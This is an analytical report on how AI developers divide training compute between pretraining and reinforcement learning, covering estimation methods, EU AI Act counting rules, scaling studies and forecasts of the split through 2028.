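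The $534,700 MiniMax spent on M1's reinforcement learning was about 0.4% of the R&D compute spending in its accounts for the year. *Thomson* shows a similar gap. The final run for the larger model cost under $450,000, compared with total development costs of about $40 million, although that total also includes staff, legal experts and suppliers.

### The available methods and their errors

Outsiders can estimate a model's split in six main ways. The errors below are errors in the RL-to-pretraining ratio.

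| Method | Information needed | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' statements | Unit, and what each stage includes | Depends on what the developer leaves out |
| Token counts | Tokens generated, tokens trained on, pretraining tokens | Too low, unless the number of attempts is a guess |
| Chips multiplied by time | Number of chips and duration of each stage | Small in GPU-hours, too high when converted to FLOP |
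| Company filings | Total spending and a separate estimate of final runs | Too high if experiments count as reinforcement learning |
| Spending on training tasks | Price of tasks and number of attempts at each | Unknown |
| Benchmark gains | Effect of everything else that changed | Usually too high |

**Developers' statements** include the best evidence and some of the worst. DeepSeek's GPU-hours for V3 and R1 come from the company's own records and count time on the same type of chip for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its "more than 10%" for V3.2 is less useful, and xAI's unlabelled chart for Grok 4 is even less so. A company promoting its reinforcement learning has a reason to choose the definition that makes its share look largest. A company can also leave out most of the reinforcement learning if it reports only the final student model and omits the specialist models used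 to train it.

**Token counts** work well when a developer publishes the number and length of attempts. Without those figures, one wrong guess can ruin the estimate. The early estimate for R1, for example, got the number of attempts wrong by a factor of 98.

Errors in estimated model size don't affect the estimated split, because the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio. One outside analyst, in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion, compared with about 50 billion for most open models. If those guesses were off by a factor of two, the estimated FLOP would be too, but the ratio would stay the same. The guess in the title matters more, because if Opus 4.8 does share its pretraining with Opus 4.0, an outsider has to decide whether to count only the newest round of reinforcement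 learning or every round since that pretraining.

An estimate based on an accurate token count can still understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Memory traffic limits how fast a model generates tokens, and *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* explains that this traffic depends on all of the model's parameters, not just the active ones. Two mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters can therefore take very different amounts of chip time per token, even if they need the same FLOP.

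Token counts also leave out the compute used by other models that run alongside the one in training. Lambert lists graders and models that monitor reasoning. OpenAI said in August 2026 that such monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. If the same overhead applied to every training attempt, generation would rise from 2 to 2.4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the minimum for reinforcement learning would rise from 8 to 8.4, or 5%. In a run where generation takes 80% of the chip time, total chip time would rise by about 16%.

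Outsiders can reliably calculate the ratio of GPU-hours between two stages when a developer publishes the number of chips and the duration for both. Microsoft AI published the number of chips for its largest reinforcement learning job but not the duration, so the job's total GPU-hours are unknown. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP adds a large error. An outsider who assumes 30% utilization for a run that achieved 1% to 5% will overstate the FLOP by a factor of 6 to 30.

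Outsiders have to estimate even the number of chips a closed developer has. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The gap is larger for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate is about 30% higher than the capacity estimate.

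The size of Anthropic's fleet is harder to estimate. The main source is the memo OpenAI wrote for investors. Its figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its fleet.

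Estimates like these can come within a few tens of percent of a company's total compute, which most companies keep private, but they don't show how the chips were used. At Epoch's conversion rates, Patel's figure of 200 megawatts for Mythos equals between 150,000 and 190,000 H100 equivalents, or at most 220 to 270 million chip-hours over two months. Nobody can do the same calculation for Mythos's reinforcement learning, because Patel gave neither the power nor the duration.

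**Company filings** are audited, and investors can sue over false statements in them. But MiniMax and Z.ai reported total spending without breaking it down by training stage. Their filings therefore help rule out implausibly large final runs but are little help in estimating how a run's compute was split between stages. Denain and Wu hope for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public, though the new filings will have the same weakness unless they list training stages separately.

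**Spending on training tasks** has grown. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. The manager said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese news report on a SemiAnalysis discussion, puts the laboratories' combined data budgets for 2026 at over $10 billion and reports that a single high-quality software engineering task can cost more than $10,000.

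None of this can be converted into compute, because a developer can run any number of attempts at a task. If a task costs $10,000 and each attempt uses $1 of chip time, a thousand attempts would cost a tenth as much as the task, and a million would cost a hundred times as much.

Scale AI's share is also a weak guide to the split because the quarter and the half are shares of one supplier's business, in a market where pretraining barely appears. Customers hire Scale for work that needs people, such as designing tasks and writing examples. Pretraining mostly uses text that already exists, so a developer could double its pretraining compute without ordering anything more from Scale.

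### Why benchmark scores reveal little

Outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's results how much compute went to reinforcement learning, even when they can rule out new pretraining. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series shared one base model. If so, the gains between them must come from post-training, but the cause could be more reinforcement learning, better tasks, a more efficient algorithm or examples from a stronger model.

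In Qwen's test on an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation produced higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Anyone who guessed the amount of reinforcement learning from the scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses during the test. Alongside its chart of training compute for o1, OpenAI released a second chart, which Lambert reproduces, showing that AIME accuracy rises with test-time compute. A comparison between two models therefore has to hold test-time compute constant. Outsiders often can't do this, because closed developers choose how much compute each effort setting uses.

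Even if nothing else changed, the calculation would be fragile. When each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points, small differences in scores correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose tenfold more reinforcement learning adds 20 percentage points on an exam with 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer looks like

10^(3.3 / 20) ≈ 1.5

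times as much compute. If better training data lets the model solve five more problems, an outsider who credits the gain to compute will infer almost seven times too much. Errors of this kind usually go upwards, since most other improvements also raise scores. They can go the other way when a benchmark is nearly solved, because further training then has little room to show.

### What the European Union requires developers to count

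Governments can ask for numbers that outsiders have to guess. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain what developers should include in that total. As a general rule, they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whatever the numerical precision of the operations. The guidelines then give examples:

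| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose parameters they merge into the new one | Training the teacher models used in distillation |
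| | Training reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Reinforcement learning updates clearly count toward training compute. The attempts probably do too, since they are private data that the model generates for its own training. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. A group of attempts that all fail would therefore count even though the model learns nothing from it, which removes a common source of undercounting. The examples mention only the compute for training a grader, but the general rule seems to include the compute for running one too.

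The treatment of specialists is much less satisfactory. The developer in the earlier example used 100 units of compute for pretraining, 2 for each of ten specialists and 0.5 for distillation. If it distills the specialists into one model, it may leave out their training and report 100.5 units. If it averages their parameters instead, it must report 120. The way a developer merges its specialists therefore determines whether the total includes most of its reinforcement learning.

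This could determine which models the extra obligations cover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple rule, so post-training equal to a little over 6% of that would bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek merged its specialist models by distillation, and could leave the compute used to train them out of the total.

Developers may estimate training compute from either token counts or chip time, and the European Commission asks for the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to judge whether a model passes a compute threshold, but not to work out the split. If pretraining took 100 units and reinforcement learning took 20, a developer could report any total from roughly 92 to 171. An outsider who knew the pretraining figure exactly and subtracted it from the reported total might get anything from about −8 to 71 units for reinforcement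 learning.

Very little of this information reaches the public. A developer whose model passes the threshold, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs such documents to a confidential platform. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding but guide enforcement, which began in August 2026. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice keep further technical records, but under the code's *Model Documentation Form* they give the AI Office the parts meant for it only on request.

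The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A place on that list would suggest that a model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* describes the summary's sections on datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data from other models. The summary could reveal that a developer had trained on output from another company's model, but not how much compute the developer used.

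In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (December 2026) urged AI companies to publish each model's training compute, which they could do immediately. That would settle many arguments about total compute. To settle the split as well, companies would have to report GPU-hours and FLOP for each stage and say whether the figures include specialists and earlier models.

### Claims in order of confidence

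| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning took at most 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and 9.1% for Olmo 3 Think | Very high | Developers published hours for both stages |
| Final runs take a minority of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | High | The result survives wide ranges for price and utilization |
| Preference tuning takes a few percent of post-training compute at most in open reasoning models | Fairly high | Published hours and step counts agree, but for few models |
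| Most training-related compute at Anthropic and OpenAI, including experiments, now goes to post-training | Moderate | One firm's estimate, with unclear categories |
| Reinforcement learning takes chip time of the same order as pretraining in some leading closed models | Moderate | xAI's chart and indirect evidence, without published hours |
| Reinforcement learning takes more chip time than pretraining in most leading closed models | Low | Patel's account of Mythos fits either answer |
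| Reinforcement learning takes more FLOP than pretraining in a leading closed model | Very low | Utilization would make this much harder than equal chip time |
| Verifiable rewards take a particular share of post-training compute at any closed developer | None | No developer has published the division |

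## What scaling studies and growth trends suggest about the future split

How developers divide their compute in future depends partly on the returns to reinforcement learning. They have a reason to keep raising its share as long as each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model as much as the last one did, and the same chips wouldn't do more good in pretraining. Until late 2025, the main public evidence was OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. Two experimental studies have since measured the returns directly, though on far smaller models.

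### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how results grow with compute. The team, from Meta and several universities, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. Every 100 steps, it tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from training. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

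R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, for example, a run achieves 9% of the total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid therefore adds 41% of the total gain, and the next adds 8%.

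The straight line in OpenAI's chart for o1 could be the middle of such a curve. If so, the chart shows that more compute was still helping, but not how much further the gains would go.

To test whether the curve could predict results, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. The curve's ceiling was 0.61 for ScaleRL, the team's best recipe, and three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of about 0.02 either way.

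These predictions are good, but they extend the data by only a factor of two or three, and developers planning a much larger run need to extend it by ten or a hundred. The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. In these runs, more compute meant more passes over the same 52,000 or so problems, so a developer that keeps adding new problems could do better than the curve predicts.

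The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. Under an earlier recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

In the result most relevant to the split, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Scout has 17 billion active parameters, so its pretraining takes about twice as much compute per token. Pretraining a better base model can therefore replace a good deal of reinforcement learning, and a developer has to compare how much compute each would take.

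### The best split in a chess experiment

That comparison requires many models with different amounts of both kinds of training, which would be extremely expensive at full scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a cheaper version using small chess models. The researchers pretrained the models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

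From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the team derived a joint law for the share of puzzles a model solves on its first attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's error in predicting moves after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

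Under this law, pretraining lowers L, which raises the score at any given amount of reinforcement learning. A larger T also increases g, so each further increase in reinforcement learning raises the score more.

The researchers then used the law to estimate the best way to divide budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. These shares equal about 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, ignoring the small amount for SFT. The predicted score was nearly flat around the best split, so the exact split is less important than it may seem, but the upward trend was more robust.

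In the chess experiment, the best model size grew roughly with the 0.63 power of pretraining compute, so going from 50 to 680 million parameters took about 60 times as much compute. The best share therefore rose by a little over 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. If large language models followed the same trend from 10²¹ FLOP to Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶, the best share would reach just over 50%, close to what xAI's chart showed.

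The agreement isn't evidence that either figure is right. The extrapolation covers a factor of 500,000, and the law was less accurate for the largest models in its data. When the team left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from smaller models, the typical error was 0.048, about three times the error for any other size. The law also sets no upper limit on gains. The researchers warn that it describes only the part of the curve before gains level off, so it would overstate the value of reinforcement learning at very large budgets.

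Chess is also an unusually favourable subject. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, a computer can check every answer exactly, and both kinds of training use the same game. A language model, by contrast, learns from text on many subjects and then practises on a few. The researchers say their numbers are not quantitative predictions for language models.

Even within chess, the best split depends on the goal. When the goal was to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, larger models gained little or nothing from reinforcement learning, and additional pretraining often helped more.

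In a test on language, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints taken after between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This supports the form of the law, but the team couldn't estimate the best share of compute for reinforcement learning because it tested only one model size.

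### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Toby Ord has made two arguments that reinforcement learning is a poor use of additional compute. The first, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much information a model can learn from.

In pretraining, every token tells the model something. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns one result per attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries

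H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. A long agent task that takes a million tokens supplies about 3 million times less per token than pretraining. As developers train on longer tasks, the information per token keeps falling.

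Ord notes several limits to this argument. His figures are maximums, and a model may learn less from either source. Rewards for partial success could carry more information. Some information is also much more valuable than the rest. For example, whether a solution works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. He suspects that the practical drawback of reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth, because it produces deep skill in the subjects developers choose, while pretraining improves a model's abilities in many subjects that nobody had in mind.

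The second argument is from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, in which Ord compares the slopes of the two AIME charts that OpenAI released with o1. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. The later chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

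To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute does, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes

(10³)² = 10⁶

times more reinforcement learning. To get one such jump, equal to a GPT generation, from reinforcement learning alone, Ord calculates, xAI would have to replace every chip in its 200,000-chip cluster with five data centres the size of the whole cluster.

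Developers still had good reason to scale up reinforcement learning (RL), because they started with so little of it. If r is the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies their combined compute by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| Ratio before | Ratio after | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

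The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing to total training compute, while the last requires more than five times the previous total for what may be the same gain. Ord concluded in late 2025 that the leading laboratories might get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability by scaling reinforcement learning, after which they could no longer scale it without greatly increasing total training compute.

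### Replies to Ord

The information argument doesn't fully explain the poor scaling. A commenter on the essay, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, pointed out that a constant disadvantage doesn't change the slope. If reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart shifts to the right but rises just as steeply. The slope is shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training.

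Ord accepted this and suggested one way it could grow. DeepSeek's January paper on R1 showed that attempts got longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. This would halve the slope, which isn't enough to explain Ord's figures, where the slope for reinforcement learning is a third of the slope for pretraining. Jacob guessed that the true disadvantage is a power of 1.5 to 2 instead of 3. To match 100 times more pretraining compute, a developer would then need 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, not a million times more.

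Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts that lack full details, and that better methods can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO's. The comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3, but doubling the slope would close the gap that Ord found between reinforcement learning and test-time compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI recommends treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution.

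A third reply is that test-time compute can't always replace reinforcement learning. An older model may never solve some problems that a newer one can, however long it works on them. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes some new tasks possible but, like Ord, thinks it does so largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. The finding that longer attempts raise the ceiling on performance is consistent with this.

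Ord's two arguments are strongest as a reason to expect slower progress per unit of compute once reinforcement learning is no longer cheap. They are much weaker as a reason to expect its share to shrink. Suppose a model's quality rises by a with each tenfold increase in pretraining and by b with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and that the gains simply add up. Moving a little compute between stages stops helping when

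b / RL compute = a / pretraining compute

so the best ratio is b / a, whatever the total budget. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a third as much as one in pretraining. The best ratio is then 33%, or a 25% share. Jacob's guess gives ratios of 50% to 67%. None of these is near zero, and the lowest is between the two best ratios in the chess experiment.

The result applies to whichever resource limits the developer. If that resource is chip time, 33% is a ratio in GPU-hours, and the ratio in FLOP would be lower.

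Real gains don't simply add up, as in the chess law, and they may not be logarithmic. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Ord's essay, argued that if the two kinds of training scale differently, the best ratio will drift towards one extreme as budgets grow. But he expected each stage to keep at least 10–30% of the compute as long as scaling it still helped, because each teaches things the other can't. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and practice in a specific environment can teach skills that ordinary text doesn't contain.

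In Nesov's example of a 10²⁸ FLOP budget, a developer might give reinforcement learning 70% of the compute even if its best share were only 5% for skills that either stage could teach, because the skills that only reinforcement learning can teach matter more. His percentages are guesses, but his reasoning shows why comparing slopes on one mathematics exam can't settle the split.

### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

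In a May 2025 newsletter on reasoning models, Epoch AI forecast that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The forecast of when reinforcement learning compute will match frontier training compute depends on the starting estimate. Epoch AI took R1's reinforcement learning to be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and frontier training compute to be just above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the first grows tenfold every four months and the second fourfold a year, reinforcement learning catches up about 11 months after R1's release, at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's later disclosure implies that R1-Zero's run used only about 0.6 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Starting from that figure, at the same growth rates,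 catching up takes 19 to 21 months, until between August and October 2026.

At xAI, reinforcement learning seems to have caught up with pretraining before either date, at least by one measure. The company's chart for Grok 4, published two months after the forecast, showed reinforcement learning level with pretraining, probably in chip time. A month before that launch, Patel and AJ were still asking what was keeping reinforcement learning from matching pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling reinforcement learning while still optimizing pretraining.

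Open-weight developers that do their own pretraining moved much more slowly. DeepSeek's ratio was only a little over 10% in December 2025.

Measured in chip time, the first half of the forecast was therefore roughly right for at least one leading developer. No published figure shows that it was right in FLOP. Reinforcement learning could also match a model's own pretraining compute without reaching the frontier that Epoch AI had in mind. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-5 because its base model was small.

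Nobody outside the companies can yet test the predicted slowdown to about fourfold growth a year, because no leading developer has since published reinforcement learning compute for two successive models. But growth has to slow somewhat once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. If it already takes half of the compute for final runs, giving it the other half can at most double its compute. Any further growth has to come from more chips, more efficient use of them, or longer runs.

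The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than tenfold every few months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Individual companies can grow faster by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it had room to expand. But raising its share from 12.5% to 50% would add only a factor of four on top of the growth in supply.

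### How long reinforcement learning takes to catch up

For developers below a ratio of 100%, the time to catch up depends on the starting ratio r and on how much faster reinforcement learning grows than pretraining. If reinforcement learning grows by a factor G each year and pretraining by a factor P, the two are equal after

t = ln(1 / r) / ln(G / P)

years. Take a ratio of 5%, close to R1's in GPU-hours, and pretraining that grows fourfold a year. Growing tenfold every four months means growing 1,000-fold a year, so

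t = ln(20) / ln(1,000 / 4) ≈ 0.54 years

or about 6.5 months. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year instead, t = ln(20) / ln(2.5) ≈ 3.3 years. If it grows only fourfold, it never catches up.

| Starting ratio | Pretraining growth | RL grows tenfold every four months | RL grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fourfold a year | 6.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 5% | None | 5 months | 1.3 years |
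| 0.5% | Fourfold a year | 11.5 months | 5.8 years |

The second row resembles what xAI and OpenAI appear to have done in 2025, when each scaled up reinforcement learning while keeping pretraining compute or the base model unchanged. The last row starts at about the upper end of R1-Zero's ratio in FLOP. It describes much the same training as the first row, but the change of unit moves the date by five months on the fast path and two and a half years on the slow one.

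Reinforcement learning would match pretraining in chip time before matching it in FLOP, and the gap between the two dates depends on utilization. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions, reinforcement learning does half as many operations as pretraining in the same chip time, so on the slow path it would reach equal FLOP nine months later. If its utilization were one-fifth of pretraining's, as Grok 4's prices suggested, the gap would be 21 months.

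Neither growth rate fits DeepSeek's record. Its ratios for R1 and V3.2 imply a minimum growth rate at which reinforcement learning compute roughly doubles each year. At that rate, it would fall behind pretraining compute that grows fourfold a year. The actual growth may have been faster, but other developers won't necessarily all repeat OpenAI's jump from o1 to o3.

### What could raise or lower the ratio

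In its forecast, Epoch AI stressed the limit set by the **supply of training tasks**. Problems become less useful for training as the model improves, and ScaleRL permanently drops any with a pass rate of 90% or more. A developer that runs out of suitable problems may gain little from buying more chip time.

Kantrowitz reported that suppliers such as Scale AI are responding to the demand. In reply to Ord, Jacob argued that adding compute was easier than adding tasks while reinforcement learning was cheap, but that developers will find it worthwhile to spend more on tasks as compute becomes the larger expense. He expected this to improve the returns on compute.

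**Longer attempts** would raise the ratio even if developers added no tasks at all. Going from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens per attempt takes about 2.3 times as much compute for the same number of attempts, before counting attention. In his essay on information, Ord cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which found that the length of task that models can complete was doubling every seven months. If the tokens per attempt grew at the same pace, compute for a fixed number of attempts would grow by

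2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

times a year, nearly as fast as Epoch AI's figure for training compute as a whole. Models may learn to work more concisely, though. Epoch AI notes that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 5 million that December.

Scaling up pretraining again would lower the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute, at least at first. If a developer triples pretraining compute, as DeepSeek nearly did for V4, and leaves reinforcement learning unchanged, a ratio of 10% falls to 3.3%. But the chess scaling law suggests that better pretraining also increases the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which would give the developer more reason to expand both.

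The supply of text may limit how long pretraining compute can keep growing. Nesov estimated that natural text would run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining. If half of Grok 4's estimated compute was pretraining, that limit is 4 to 40 times Grok 4's pretraining compute, and fourfold annual growth from mid-2025 would reach it in one to three years. Synthetic text could raise the limit, and reinforcement learning is less exposed to it because the model generates its own training data.

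More efficient pretraining can raise the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute without any more reinforcement learning. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), from Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports that the company's recipe matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP, at a cost of about $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and it beat every open base model Magic tested at predicting unseen text.

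Magic measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, where lower is better. On private code, DeepSeek's model and a Magic model trained with about 10²³ FLOP both scored 0.202. The saving ranged from 45 times on recent research papers to 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic attributes the saving to dozens of changes in the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data.

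Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning, a ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining of 10%. If it adopts a recipe that gets the same result with one-fiftieth of the pretraining compute, pretraining falls to 2 units and the ratio rises to 500%. If it instead keeps using 100 units to train a much better base model, the ratio stays at 10%. Magic did some of both, since its larger run still used several times less compute than DeepSeek's.

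A fiftyfold saving may not carry over fully to the finished model. Magic compared how well base models predict text, not how well they perform after reinforcement learning. In the chess experiment, prediction error predicted the score well after a given amount of reinforcement learning, but the rate of improvement depended more on how many tokens the model had been trained on. A model that reaches the same error with far less data might therefore improve more slowly. Magic also gave less weight to subjects such as local news, and it couldn't test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, which aren't public. Their developers may already have achieved part of the saving.

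Reinforcement learning is becoming more efficient too. Khatri and colleagues found that when the model generated attempts continuously, without waiting for each update, it reached about the same performance ceiling with less compute because fewer chips sat idle. Improvements like this lower reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours if developers stop at the same level of performance, but may raise it if they train for longer because the returns are better.

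### Possible splits at the end of 2028

The table turns these forces into rough scenarios. It starts from two ratios in chip time at the end of 2026, 100% for a developer in the position xAI described and 10% for one in DeepSeek's, and applies two years of steady growth. For the developer that starts at 100%, all three scenarios require total compute to grow three- to fourfold a year, in line with past growth.

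| Scenario | Yearly growth, RL | Yearly growth, pretraining | From 100% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow together | 4 times | 4 times | 100% | 10% |
| Long agent tasks and cheaper pretraining | 4 times | 2 times | 400% | 40% |
| Pretraining returns, tasks run short | 2.5 times | 5 times | 25% | 2.5% |

For developers already near 100%, the first scenario is the most natural starting assumption, because logarithmic returns imply a steady ratio and a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now takes close to as much compute as a tenfold increase in everything. The second scenario becomes more likely if agent tasks keep getting longer and developers respond to cheaper pretraining by spending less on it. In the two more extreme scenarios, reinforcement learning would use 80% or 20% of the two stages' combined compute, so neither stage would become negligible.

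All three scenarios probably underestimate growth for developers whose reinforcement learning share is near 10%. These developers can still increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold while less than doubling their total training compute, so they have a strong reason to catch up if they have enough tasks to train on. The gap between open and closed developers is more likely to narrow than to persist.

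These ratios are all in chip time. If utilization in reinforcement learning were one-fifth of that in pretraining, the 400% in the second scenario would be 80% in FLOP, and the 25% in the third would be 5%.

### The preference-tuning share

The share of post-training compute that goes to preference tuning needs separate scenarios because it could rise or fall regardless of the split between pretraining and post-training. Both scaling studies also scored outputs with exact checks, so their curves don't show what additional preference tuning would gain.

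Suppose preference tuning uses 3 out of 100 units of post-training compute today, in line with its share of at most a few percent in open reasoning models. Suppose also that total post-training compute grows about fourfold a year for two years.

| Scenario | Preference share after two years |
|---|---|
| Developers keep preference tuning at its present size | 0.2% |
| Graders with written criteria take over half of a constant share | 1.5% |
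| Preference tuning grows as fast as everything else | 3% |
| Preference models also come to score a tenth of all other training | About 13% |

The first scenario needs no loss of interest in human judgement, only agent training that grows around it.

In the second scenario, compute moves into the rubric category. This would partly be a relabeling, since developers often train the graders on preference data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. To outsiders, preference tuning would appear to shrink even if people's choices still shaped the scores.

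The last scenario would follow if developers began training agents on whether users were satisfied with the product of hours of work, such as a website or research report. Each attempt would be so long that a modest number of them would raise the share considerably. This approach would require preference models that can judge long work and withstand much longer training than DeepSeek's did, and no developer has published evidence of such a model at scale. A share between 0.2% and 3% therefore looks most likely for reasoning and coding models.
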